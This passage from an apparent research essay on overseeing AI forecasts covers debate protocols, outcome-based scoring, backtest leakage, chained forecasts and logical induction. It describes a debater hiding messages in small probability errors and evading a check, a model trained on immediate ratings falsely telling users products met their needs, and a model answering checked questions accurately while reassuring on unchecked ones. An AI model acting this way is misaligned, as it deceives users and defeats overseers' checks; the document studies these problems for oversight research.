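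Jacob Pfau, another commenter, thought the result should significantly change the views of most people who know about obfuscated arguments, unless they had already realised that the only problem was recognising honest arguments. Pfau and Barnes agreed that the next question is how often stable arguments exist. Pfau suggested testing this with questions such as whether a textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X, where the debaters can see the proof and the judge can't. The debaters would have to argue from a sense of what makes a proof natural, and Pfau was unsure what independent evidence would look like there.

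*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* outlines how a developer might argue that a model trained by debate is safe to deploy. It relies on this protocol to deal with obfuscated arguments and notes that the protocol requires stability. Irving agreed with Barnes that most experiments since the original physics debates had been too weak to detect the problem.

### The same guarantee without probabilities

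In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems, in which Bob states no probabilities. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says whether each is true. Bob first calculates ρ, the argument's sensitivity to errors, and Alice loses at once if it is above an agreed limit. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with a probability based on how much the conclusion depends on it, and the debate continues from there until the judge can check the answer.

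For the drug studies, Bob picks at random one of the studies Alice reported as favourable. If there is no majority, Alice has lied about at least a quarter of them, so he picks a false one at least one time in four. Over d levels he catches her with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, and he can repeat the debate until he is almost certain to catch her. But if the agreed limit is below 50, Alice also loses when she truthfully reports that 50 papers out of 99 support her claim.

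This guarantee is stronger than the one for prover-estimator debate, which holds only on average over many questions and requires Bob's strategy to be fitted to Alice's. Here the guarantee holds for every question, and Bob uses the same strategy whatever Alice does. He needs to know only how the argument fits together, not which subclaims are likely to be false. So, for the class of problems that both protocols cover, letting Bob use knowledge he hasn't argued for doesn't extend what the theory can guarantee.

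Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can learn about the judge only by asking questions. Any method that reaches the right answer with probability at least 1 − δ, for δ below one half, needs at least (1 − 2δ)ρᵈ answers from the judge. The proof shows that for any method, some pattern of judgements would make it fail, so learned estimates could still help in practice. If Bob has seen which kinds of claims usually turn out to be false, he could check those first and do better on typical questions, although he would have no guarantee on unusual ones. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could need fewer answers than their limit by using Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

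### Messages hidden in small errors

A debater can also hide information in the probabilities it states. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) studied an earlier protocol, debate with cross-examination, in which Alice reports the probability of each successive step of a random computation. Bob can challenge any report, and the judge then estimates that probability by sampling. Because samples vary, the judge has to tolerate small errors. In one of the paper's examples, Alice argues correctly that a bridge is unsafe but chooses evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance, which nobody asked her about.

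In the formal version, the debater raises all her probabilities slightly if a hidden fact is true and lowers them slightly if it is false. This has almost no effect on her chance of winning if the shift is below 1/(16D), where D is at least 150 and is larger when the final answer is more sensitive to small errors. For D = 150, the limit is about 0.04 percentage points. The information she leaks grows with the number of rounds times the square of the shift, so with a shift that small she would need something like millions of rounds to reveal much about the fact.

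Bob's estimates in prover-estimator debate have similar slack, though Holland and colleagues did not analyse that protocol. If he shifts a marginal probability by 0.001, he loses at most 0.001 on average in a bet on it, and he can adjust 1,023 numbers in a joint distribution over ten subclaims. Under the Brier loss, the same shift in a single forecast adds only one millionth to the expected penalty.

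As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob challenge Alice's average error over the last W rounds as well as any single report. Random errors tend to cancel over many rounds but a constant shift does not, so the check can detect shifts of 1/(D√W). W must be more than 256 for the check to catch any shift that Alice could previously get away with. With W = 10,000 and D = 150, a shift of 1/15,000 cuts her chance of winning to less than 1%, while an honest Alice with a correct claim still wins at least 60% of the time. The judge must sample more as W grows. The check detects only errors in a consistent direction, so Alice could probably evade it by alternating her shifts in a pattern that the reader of the transcript knows in advance.

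## Scoring forecasts against observed outcomes

The AI in the drug example does badly in every scheme so far because each one ends with a judge who can't assess its forecast. Outcome-deferred resolution instead scores the AI's 20% forecast against the trial result. A judge still decides whether to act on the forecast, but that decision doesn't affect the AI's score, so training no longer rewards the AI for moving its forecast towards what the judge already believed.

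### Writing a question the world can answer

The procedure has five steps:

1. The overseer rewrites the question they care about as one that some later observation will answer.
2. They fix the resolution terms in advance: the date, the source that will settle the matter, and what counts as a yes.
3. The AI states a probability, and the developer stores it with the date and the information the AI had.
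4. After the resolution date, someone looks up the answer and scores the probability with a proper scoring rule.
5. When a similar question comes up, the judge receives the AI's new forecast together with its record on the earlier ones.

In the drug example, the record might show that 23 of the 110 earlier candidates with forecasts close to 20% passed, which a judge can use without knowing any pharmacology.

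Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, had a language model write such questions from news articles. One question was who would be confirmed as prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025. The parliament's official announcement determines the correct answer, which must be the person's full name exactly as it appears there.

Even with terms like these, some questions have to be annulled. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) estimates an annulment rate of 3.9% for its machine-written questions, compared with about 8% historically on the forecasting site Metaculus. Other questions resolve to the wrong answer. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) cite an error rate of 1–5% for one automated resolver. Errors of that size obscure differences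 between small risks. If 2% of recorded outcomes are wrong at random, an event with a 0.1% chance is recorded as happening 2.1% of the time, and one with a 1% chance 3.0% of the time. A model trained on that record learns to report those figures, so its forecasts for the two events differ by only about 40%, although the true risks differ tenfold.

More gets lost when the overseer's real question has no date or source to settle it. For example, an overseer who wants to know whether a plan is safe might instead ask whether the company's log will record an incident within 90 days. The table compares two plans, using invented numbers.

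| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the plan causes harm | 10% | 30% |
| Chance that staff notice the harm within 90 days | 50% | 10% |
| Chance that they log what they notice | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of a logged incident from another cause | 3% | 3% |
| Correct forecast for the log | 6.9% | 5.3% |

A perfect forecaster gives the more dangerous plan the lower number, because its harms take longer to appear. The forecast also doesn't distinguish a brief outage from a catastrophe, since each is a single entry in the log. The overseer can partly correct for these problems by asking several questions about the same plan, such as whether an outside audit will find damage within two years or whether losses will exceed a stated sum. But no set of questions covers a harm that leaves no trace anyone would look for.

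### Training on questions that have already resolved

Waiting for new outcomes is slow, so developers mostly train on past events. In this method, called backtesting, they give the model only information from before the event, ask for a probability, and immediately score it against the known result.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) collected 10,000 yes-or-no questions from the betting site Polymarket. For each question, they picked a random date while betting was open and gave a 14-billion-parameter model the question and news headlines from before that date. The reward was the negative Brier loss. The model saw each question only once, in date order, because on a second pass it would already have learned the outcome. The training algorithm usually divides rewards by their spread, which turns scoring back into win-counting.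 With this division, 39% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with only 8% without it.

The best system also used 100,000 machine-written questions and combined seven forecasts. On 1,265 later questions, its Brier loss was 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the original model and 0.151 for Polymarket's prices at the same times. A simulation that bet one share on every question, according to whether the system's forecast was above or below the price, still made a profit of $52. This suggests that a forecaster can be less accurate than the crowd overall and still provide information the crowd has missed, which is the kind of information an overseer would want.

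A later experiment from the same company used no human-written questions in training. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) generated 5,120 questions from news articles and used a separate model with access to later news to determine the outcomes. They then trained a 32-billion-parameter model on these questions with the logarithmic score. On 293 questions that people had written for Metaculus, the trained model's Brier loss was 0.179, down from 0.247 before training, which was barely better than answering 50% every time. A model of the same generation with seven times as many parameters scored 0.211.

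Yes-or-no questions give a noisy reward because bad reasoning often reaches the right answer by luck. Chandak and colleagues therefore trained their model on questions with short written answers, and rewarded it with the sum of accuracy and a Brier-style score for its stated confidence. Rewarding accuracy alone damaged calibration, while using the Brier score alone discouraged the model from trying possible answers to hard questions. They began with about 248,000 articles and 745,000 draft questions, and kept 52,000 questions. In their tests, the resulting 8-billion-parameter model was competitive with much larger commercial models.

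Newer work also trains models to search for evidence. In *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026), a model searches the web and reads pages before forecasting on more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions. Training with a Brier reward improved calibration by 30–40% and reduced searches per question from 3.8 to 2.25. The trained model scored 0.254 on 265 questions, slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256, for about 5% of the cost. Answering 50% to every question earns 0.25 on the usual Brier scale, where lower is better, so neither score shows much accuracy on those questions. *AlphaBet* (2026) trains agents on forecasts made at several dates before the same event, which is closer to what an overseer needs when evidence about a plan arrives gradually.

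### How backtests go wrong

A backtest is fair only if the model has no information about the outcome, and Paleka and colleagues describe several ways such information can leak. One is through the choice of questions. A published test set contained questions that had resolved by January 2024, including whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. A "no" could not have been settled until 2036, so the answer had to be "yes". They found that answers could be deduced this way for at least 3.8% of the questions in that set and at least 10% in another.

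Search engines also leak later information, even when results are limited by date. A search for "Wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 gives prominent results about the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only with the pandemic, because the ranking reflects what people cared about later. Developers also can't rely on a model's stated training cutoff, the date after which it supposedly has no data. One version of GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023, but when Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it produced the correct date of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that month, though they could not rule out a lucky guess.

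*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that comparing a model's scores on events before and after its cutoff cannot establish whether it memorised the answers. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions that resolved after their cutoffs, and four of the five still did better on the older questions, the same pattern that memorisation would produce. A model legitimately knows more about the months around its cutoff than about later ones, and scores alone can't separate this knowledge from leakage. Zhang and Stadie suggest looking for a sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff, since legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, or comparing the model with a second one that cannot have seen the outcomes.

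Even a faint leak about the outcome affects the score. An honest forecast of 40% has a Brier loss of 0.36 if the event happens. If leaked hints move the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%, the loss falls by three quarters, to 0.09.

Leaks during training do a different kind of damage by teaching the model to look for them. Chandak and colleagues told the question-writing model to avoid hints about the answer, but more than 40% of the questions they selected still contained them. Training a model on the questions without removing the hints made it worse at forecasting.

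Questions written from news reports are also skewed towards things that happened. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question about whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have asked beforehand. On one set of news-based questions, even weak classifiers reached over 80% accuracy by exploiting such patterns. Other collections reflect whatever data is easy to get. Half of the 6,402 questions in one version of ForecastBench, a widely used test, came from one database of armed conflicts.

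Training on live predictions avoids most of these problems. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that writes new questions every day and updates its models as the answers come in. The paper reports that three open models improved over successive days. However, each prediction can't be scored until the outcome is known.

### How well AI systems forecast now

The best AI systems forecast public events over the next few months about as well as the best people. In summer 2026, Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). Their lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 points in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

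People and bots also compete directly in the Metaculus Cup. In summer 2025, one of Metaculus's own bots came 37th of 551, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. On the interim leaderboard for 20 August 2026 in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), bots were first, fourth and fifth, and AI systems held five of the top ten places.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion about superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. But some ForecastBench questions come with a market price that the forecaster can see. *The copier line* compares 527 forecasters with those prices and finds that 442 did worse and none demonstrably did better. Copying the market price would therefore have been a good strategy, but an AI will usually have no such price to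 copy when an overseer asks it about a developer's own plans.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the Metaculus questions are all short-term, which limits what anyone can conclude from them. Good Judgment has a commercial interest here because it sells forecasts by human superforecasters, but the objection is correct. Typical questions in spring 2026 were how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March.

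### Research judgement, tested by running the experiment

Overseers of AI research also need to know which experiments are worth running. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested models' judgment about this on eight machine-learning problems. The model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran them on a single processor for up to 40 hours of computing time. The score was the measured performance of the final solution, so a model got full credit for a hunch that worked, even if it could not have defended the hunch to a reviewer.

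The standard for each problem was the best attempt by any of 24 recruited human experts. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning roughly that it matched the expert's result in less than half the computing time. It did this without inventing new methods. None of the 540 labelled submissions from 18 models contained a component that was new to the literature.

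Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models directly for forecasts of the scores of 1,173 experiments. Each model read a description of the experiment, along with earlier experiments from the same run and their scores. Jaffe and Sherburn measured each error relative to the typical change between consecutive scores in that run. Assuming that the last score would repeat gave an average error of 0.608. No forecaster could get below about 0.211, because the same experiment gives different scores when repeated. The best models' average error was about halfway between these two figures.

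These problems suit outcome scoring unusually well, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose ones with fast, reliable measurements. When they hid the scoring method and the validation scores from Claude Opus 5.0 on four of the problems, its efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts had been able to see the scores. With four problems the drop is not statistically significant, but it is what one would expect if some of the measured judgement depends on feedback.

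### How long a record has to be

Suppose the AI has said 20% about n unrelated drugs. If it is calibrated, the expected number of passes is 0.2n, with a standard deviation of 0.4√n. If the true rate is 30%, the expected number is 0.3n, with a standard deviation of about 0.46√n. An overseer might accept a 5% chance of rejecting a calibrated AI, and want an 80% chance of catching one whose true rate is 30%. By the usual normal approximation, this requires

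0.1n = (1.64 × 0.4 + 0.84 × 0.46)√n,

so n is about 109. The same calculation for other true rates gives:

| True rate when the AI says 20% | Resolved forecasts needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 13 |
| One third | about 60 |
| 30% | about 110 |
| 25% | about 420 |

A short record is enough to show that the AI's forecasts are useful. After about 13 trials, the company can tell whether drugs rated at 20% succeed less often than the 50% base rate. It may not need much more precision, because 20% and 30% are both below the one-third threshold for running the trial.

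If only one forecast in ten falls near 20%, collecting 110 such forecasts takes about 1,100 resolved questions. If those 110 come in groups of ten related drugs, with a correlation of 0.1 between outcomes within a group, the overseer needs nearly twice as many. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the professionals in Metaculus's spring 2026 contest answered 99 questions in total. That is enough to compare average scores but far too few to check whether events a forecaster puts at 20% happen about 20% of the time.

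### From checked questions to unchecked ones

An overseer wants the AI's forecasting record because it might justify trusting the AI where no outcome is available yet. This inference is ordinary sampling when the scored forecasts are chosen at random. Suppose the AI forecasts the results of 1,000 proposed experiments, and the lab then picks 100 at random and runs them. The average loss on those 100 is an unbiased estimate of the average loss on all 1,000. If individual losses have a standard deviation of 0.2, the estimate is typically off by about 0.02. This holds whatever the AI's motives, because it had to answer before anyone knew which experiments the lab would run.

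Most unchecked questions, though, take too long to check, cost too much to check or have no agreed answer, so a random sample can't include them. Trusting the AI on these questions then depends on assuming that whatever makes it accurate on the checked ones also works here. This is somewhat plausible, because the same model answers both kinds and weighing evidence without exaggerating is useful almost everywhere.

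The experimental evidence on whether forecasting gains carry over to other questions and tasks is mixed. The gain from training on machine-written questions was larger on the Metaculus questions (0.068) than on new machine-written ones (0.045). But both sets concerned public events, and the training questions looked only days or weeks ahead. Chandak and colleagues report that calibration gains from forecasting carried over to several unrelated benchmarks. The gains in the experiments by Damani and colleagues partly carried over too. Karkar and Chopra (2025) found in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* that forecasting ability varied widely with the subject and wording of a question. Paleka and colleagues saw little evidence in 2025 that success on forecasting benchmarks reflected a general ability.

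All of this evidence comes from questions with known answers, so it can show transfer only between different kinds of checkable questions. For research proposals that nobody has carried out, Anthropic had to rely on opinion. Its TASTE benchmark scores models by their agreement with experienced safety researchers on 92 pairs of proposals, and Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the benchmark's labels 77% of the time. This is still judge-based scoring, because a high score would show that a model predicts researchers' preferences.

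A model may also be able to identify which questions will be checked, since a deadline and a named source are strong clues. It could forecast accurately on questions with those features and give reassuring answers to questions like "Is this plan safe?" without hurting its record. This could happen without any scheming, because training on outcomes rewards accuracy on the first kind of question and has no direct effect on the second, where the model may keep whatever habits it learned from trying to please users. Overseers can make the checked questions harder to identify by wording both kinds alike and choosing at random which to resolve, but only where they could resolve any of them if necessary.

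Rare disasters are the hardest case. Suppose an AI gives each of 300 plans a 0.1% chance of disaster, and the true chance is 1%. To detect the error as reliably as in the drug calculation, the overseer needs all 300 outcomes, and should expect about three disasters. An average score can also hide poor forecasting of rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 questions about events with an even chance and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but answers 50% on the rest has an average Brier loss of 0.125. A forecaster who answers 5% for every rare event, but cuts the loss on the even-chance questions from 0.25 to 0.15, averages about 0.1 and looks better.

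An overseer can instead ask the AI to predict warning signs, such as whether an agent will try to exceed its permissions in the next month. These happen often enough to build a track record. But that record measures only how well the AI predicts warning signs, and estimating the chance of a disaster from them still requires an argument.

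## Handling outcomes that arrive late

Forecasts about the drug trial can't be scored for four years, but the company has to decide now whether to run the trial, and the developer would like to train the model now. Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, have part of the same problem, because a bet ties up the trader's money until the outcome is known.

### What the wait costs

At 5% interest, a contract certain to pay $1 in ten years is worth 1/1.05¹⁰, or about 61 cents, today. Anyone who read that price as a probability would think the event was in doubt. Waiting also takes away the reward for correcting pricing mistakes. Suppose a ten-year contract costs 90 cents and a trader knows the true probability is 95%. Buying and holding the contract would earn the trader an expected (0.95/0.90)^(1/10) − 1, or about half a percent a year. A savings account pays more, so the trader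 has no reason to buy the contract and correct its price.

The expected return also differs between the two sides of a bet. If an event has a 20% chance and "yes" costs 18 cents, a buyer expects a return of 11%. If "yes" costs 22 cents, a trader correcting the price must buy "no" for 78 cents and expects only 2.6%. For unlikely events, traders therefore correct a price that is too low sooner than one that is too high, and the reverse holds for likely events. According to *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026), Antweiler worked this out in 2012 and concluded that long waits push prices towards 50%.

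A model in training doesn't lose interest on money while it waits for a score. Even if the developer multiplied every score by 0.61, reporting the honest probability would still earn the model the highest score on average. But the score may come too late to train the model that made the forecast. A developer that replaces its model every six months will be on the eighth replacement when a four-year trial ends. Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting* also raises the concern that a model that cares only about doing well in ways people can verify soon after it answers may not try hard on a question that resolves years later. The myopia that Hubinger wanted for market making would have this drawback.

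### How accurate long-dated prices and forecasts are

Real markets show the bias that Antweiler predicted. Page and Clemen (2013) studied 1,787 markets on Intrade and found that prices were fairly well calibrated near the end but significantly biased for distant events. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) reports the same pattern in every subject it covers on the newer sites Kalshi and Polymarket. Its estimated slope implies that a sports contract priced at 70% more than a month ahead wins about 81% of the time. At 5% interest, locked capital would explain a gap that large only if the wait were about three years, so it can't be the only cause.

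Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, tried to measure how much of the bias comes from waiting. They treat a price as the probability multiplied by a discount that depends on the time until payment. For months in 2025, Polymarket traders could pay about 96 cents for a contract that paid $1 if Jesus Christ did not return that year, and the 4-cent difference probably reflects the wait more than doubt about the outcome.

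Among contracts priced at 90 cents or more, the favourite won more often than its price implied, and the gap grew by about 1.7 percentage points for every extra 100 days until resolution. Correcting for the estimated discount removed between 48% and 88% of that growth, depending on how Gebele and Matthes estimated it. They inferred the discount from contracts whose outcomes looked almost certain, so their estimate would be too large if those prices also reflected real doubt about the outcome.

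The correction improves overall accuracy very little. The Brier loss was 0.032 for prices within 30 days of settlement and 0.107 for those more than 180 days away, mostly because distant events are harder to predict. The correction lowered the second figure only to 0.106.

Both sites now pay interest on some or all open bets. It is too early to measure the effect on long markets, so Maresca simulated them with language models as traders. Lengthening the wait from four days to two years biased prices by only 0.72 points, compared with about 6 in Antweiler's theory. Interest removed about 83% of the loss in accuracy and raised the share of their wealth that traders invested from 17% to 62%. Language models may trade more rationally than people, so the small bias is weaker evidence than the Intrade data. The problem persists because a growing share of the money in these markets is in contracts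 that resolve slowly, according to *Prediction Market Open Interest Hits $1B as Capital Stays Locked* (Chepkova, 2026).

The markets underrated favourites, but forecasters can also overrate them. A comment on the forum post *data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* gives formulas for correcting forecasts according to how far ahead they were made. The formulas imply that events forecast at 80% happened about 74% of the time when they were less than a year away, and 58% of the time when they were more than five years away. Rethink Priorities considers it an open question how far skill at short-term forecasts carries over to long-term ones.

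### Indicators agreed in advance

The simplest remedy is to score forecasts of earlier events. The developer and the judge agree on events that will occur within months and are relevant to the final result, and they use past cases to estimate how closely each event correlates with that result. The model forecasts these events, and the developer scores the forecasts when the events occur.

In the drug trial, the indicator might be a blood marker measured after six months. Suppose the marker improved in 80% of past drugs that passed and 40% of those that failed. A model that gives the drug a 20% chance of passing should forecast a 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 48% chance that the marker improves, and a model that gives it 50% should forecast 60%. The gap between their forecasts shrinks from 30 points to 12. By the earlier calculation of record length, the developer needs about 105 marker results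 to tell the two models apart, instead of about 13 trial results, but each marker result arrives three and a half years earlier.

This works only if the indicator reflects the information behind the AI's forecast. If the AI forecasts 20% because drugs of this kind tend to cause harm in the third year, the marker may still improve as often as usual, and the AI gets no credit for that information. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about training on short-term rewards. Such training assumes that later consequences do not change which action is best. When they do, neither a larger model nor more data fixes the error.

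Someone also has to find good indicators. *improving judgments of existential risk* describes a hypothetical world heading towards a great-power war in the 2030s without knowing it. Forecasts of short-term events would help only if forecasters were watching the events that lead to the war, so the paper proposes that forecasting tournaments reward people for identifying early warnings.

For a risk that recurs, the developer can keep the real question and shorten its window. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Introducing Rolling Question Formats* describes a question about the chance of a shooting conflict in the South China Sea in the next six months. Every month, the window moves forward and the site produces scores. A single trial can't be scored this way because it has no such series of windows.

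### Chained forecasts

Redwood Research proposes replacing one distant forecast with a chain of short ones. At each step, the model predicts what it will predict at the next step, and the developer rewards it according to that next prediction. The developer scores only the last prediction against the real outcome.

The four-year trial with quarterly links needs 16 forecasts. The developer scores each forecast three months later against the next one, and scores the sixteenth against the trial result. If a new model takes over during the trial, it supplies the next forecast, so the old model still gets a score while it is in use.

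The argument for expecting honest forecasts works backward from the last one. Under the squared loss, a forecaster does best by reporting the average value of whatever the developer will score it against. The sixteenth forecast, which is scored against the outcome, should therefore be the true probability given everything known by then. The fifteenth is scored against the sixteenth, so it should be the average of the possible sixteenth forecasts, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose early data will raise the honest forecast to 50% with probability 0.25 and lower it to 10% otherwise. The average is 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10% = 20%, which is also the honest probability before the data arrive. The same reasoning applies to each earlier forecast, back to today's, and doesn't require the model to explain any of them.

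Small errors add up over a series of forecasts, for example if the model consistently reports one percentage point more than it expects the next forecast to be.

| Time between forecasts | Links | Today's forecast if the truth is 20% | First score arrives after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 16 | 36% | Three months |
| One year | 4 | 24% | One year |
| Four years | 1 | 21% | Four years |

With quarterly links, the forecast has crossed the one-third threshold, so the company runs a trial that it expects to make $8 million but that loses $40 million on average. Training barely corrects the upward bias, because the bias raises the expected squared loss by only 0.0001 at each link. A single forecast that was 16 points too high would add 0.0256 to the expected squared loss when scored against the trial result, 256 times as much.

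The developer can detect this kind of error before any trial ends. Honest forecasts have an average change of zero, whereas these would fall by an average of one point a quarter. If forecasts typically move by 5 points in a quarter, about 150 changes on unrelated questions are enough to detect the drift. If the final forecast is mistaken but all the earlier ones correctly predicted it, there is no drift to detect, and only trial results can reveal the mistake.

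Reinforcement learning offers plenty of experience with such chains. In temporal-difference learning, a model estimates its future reward and trains each estimate on its own estimate one step later. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) found that errors accumulate over long tasks and that making the model larger helped little or not at all. *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026) shows that links spanning h steps can reduce the accumulated error by up to a factor of h. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (2026) gives the approximate squared error for a task of H steps with links of n steps as

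(H/n) × L + (1 − 1/n)² × H² × A².

L measures the error at each link, and A measures how much better or worse the recorded actions were than those of the policy under study. Raising n from 1 to 4 on a 16-step task cuts the first term from 16L to 4L but raises the second from zero to 144A². The second term doesn't apply to a forecaster that takes no actions, so the main drawback of longer links is that the score arrives later.

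The developer should also train each forecast only on its own link. Suppose news raises the honest forecast from 20% to 50%. Reporting 50% immediately gives the previous forecast a squared loss of 0.09. A model trained on its total loss would do better to report 30%, 40% and then 50%, for a total loss of 0.03, and the company would get the full update two quarters late.

If a chain of forecasts never reaches an outcome, it can reward forecasters for agreeing even when they are wrong. If the company cancels the trial, sixteen forecasts of 90% agree perfectly and all earn the best possible score. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) look for conditions under which forecasters stay honest without an outcome.

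In a discussion of *higher order forecasts*, one reader suggests a chain of forecasts with yearly links for a question about 2050, and another replies that ordinary markets should already work this way. A trader who expects a higher price next week can buy now and sell then. That trader doesn't have to wait for the outcome, but someone must always hold the contract, so its price still includes a discount for waiting.

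### Training on the past

Backtesting on past events avoids the wait for outcomes, but developers have mostly used it for questions about the near future. One question from Turtel and colleagues, with a news cutoff of 15 January 2026, is whether the US government will announce an end to its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before 1 March, about six weeks later.

A four-year backtest requires a model whose training data ends at least four years ago. If a model's training data ends in January 2026, then in December 2026 a developer can fairly test it only on forecasts up to about eleven months ahead. To test four-year forecasts, the developer has to train a model on data that stops in 2022, and that model will lack much of what makes the current one useful.

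The order of training questions matters too. Paleka and colleagues point out that a model trained on an election result can infer something about who won the primaries before it. Sorting the questions by date prevents this, but they argue that it doesn't reproduce the task of predicting further ahead. With four-year questions, the model would train on the answer to one question before forecasting others that opened years before that answer was known.

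### Judging after simulated consequences

Another way to avoid waiting is to simulate what would happen. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, developed reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation for AI systems that advise people. Developers commonly train such systems on ratings that users give right after a conversation. The user then has to guess how the advice will turn out, and the AI can raise its rating by making the user too optimistic. In hindsight simulation, training goes as follows:

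1. The AI advises a user, who may be simulated.
2. The user makes a decision, such as buying a television.
3. A separate simulation works out the consequences, such as whether the television has the resolution the user wanted.
4. The user or another evaluator sees the consequences and then rates the advice.

The simulation must not depend on what the AI told the user. Then the AI can't earn a better rating by changing what the user expects, even if the simulation is sometimes wrong.

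Liang and colleagues tested this with language models playing the users, in online shopping, restaurant recommendations and course advice. They measured how well each purchase served the user. An item that failed the user's requirement scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and a suitable item scored up to 1, depending on whether a cheaper one would have done. These are the shopping results for a 7-billion-parameter model, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1:

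| When the evaluator rated the advice | Satisfaction | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Right after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After consequences simulated by a 70-billion-parameter model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After consequences simulated by the adviser's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The model trained on immediate ratings had learned to say that products met requirements when they didn't. In a study with 200 people, the two advisers got almost the same rating straight after the conversation (3.74 and 3.69 out of 5). Once buyers learned what they had bought, the rating of the adviser trained on immediate feedback fell to 2.65, while the other's was 3.71. Of the people who used the adviser trained on immediate feedback, 64% regretted their decision, compared with 23% of those who used the other.

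In these experiments, finding out the consequences meant looking up a product's features. Simulating a drug trial would require knowing whether the drug works, which is what the company is trying to find out. If the simulator passes half of all drugs and the developer scores forecasts against its results, the AI learns to forecast 50%. If the simulator draws on the AI's own knowledge and passes 20%, the AI learns to forecast 20%, without having to justify it. Hindsight simulation could therefore get a model to report its own estimate instead of what pleases the judge, but it can't show whether the estimate is right. Liang and colleagues also expect simple simulations to fall short when consequences unfold over many stages.

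### Logical induction

Outcomes arrive late in mathematics too, because a claim may be true long before anyone proves it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements while a slow theorem prover works through them. The paper treats each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. The traders who buy and sell these shares are computer programs that have to produce their orders reasonably quickly.

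A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay below some fixed amount. A market that no such trader can exploit is a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer can run one. Each day, their algorithm combines the orders of a growing collection of traders, each with a limited budget, and finds prices at which the combination can gain almost nothing. Such prices exist because every trader's orders must change smoothly with prices.

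The traders never give reasons. A trader that detects a pattern can profit from it before anyone has a proof, and its trades move the price. For example, a program might always output 0, 1 or 2, although nobody can prove this in general. The claim can be proved for each input, but only by running the program, which might take one day for the first input, ten for the second and a hundred for the third. Garrabrant and colleagues' theorem covers any list of true, provable statements that a computer can write down quickly, including these. For any margin ε > 0, the price of the nth statement on day n is above 1 − ε for every n after some day N, even if the statement's proof is still far in the future.

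The proof uses a trader that buys a share whenever the price is below 1 − ε, waits for the statement to be proved, collects $1 and starts again. If the price were below 1 − ε infinitely often, the trader would make at least ε each time and exploit the market, which is impossible.

This argument holds only if traders don't mind waiting. At 5% interest, a trader would pay no more than 61 cents for a statement whose proof was ten years away, so the price could stay there for good. A developer who wants the same result from real traders has to pay them interest.

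The theorem also gives no date for day N. Someone could replace the first million days of prices with nonsense and the market would still be a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that no program can calculate, for every provable statement, a date after which its price will stay above 1 − ε. With such a program, one could decide whether any statement has a proof by searching for a proof while checking whether the price was 1 − ε or lower after that date. Logicians have long known that no program can decide this. An overseer who sees a price of 20% today therefore can't tell from the theorem whether the market has had enough time to get it right.

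The guarantees are weaker still when results come late and depend on one another. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) shows that if delays can grow without limit, even an optimal forecaster's rate of avoidable error may not fall to zero. The paper's algorithm converges on the best predictions by judging forecasters only on a sparse selection of independent questions, but the paper gives only very weak bounds on how long this takes. With four-year trials, a developer who waited for each result before making the next scored forecast would have five results after 20 years. Running many trials at once helps only if their results are largely independent.

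## Scoring answers that will never be checked

If the company cancels the drug trial, there will be no result to compare with the 20% forecast. Many questions that matter to overseers also stay open, for several reasons, and what a developer can do about it depends on the reason.

### Why a question stays open

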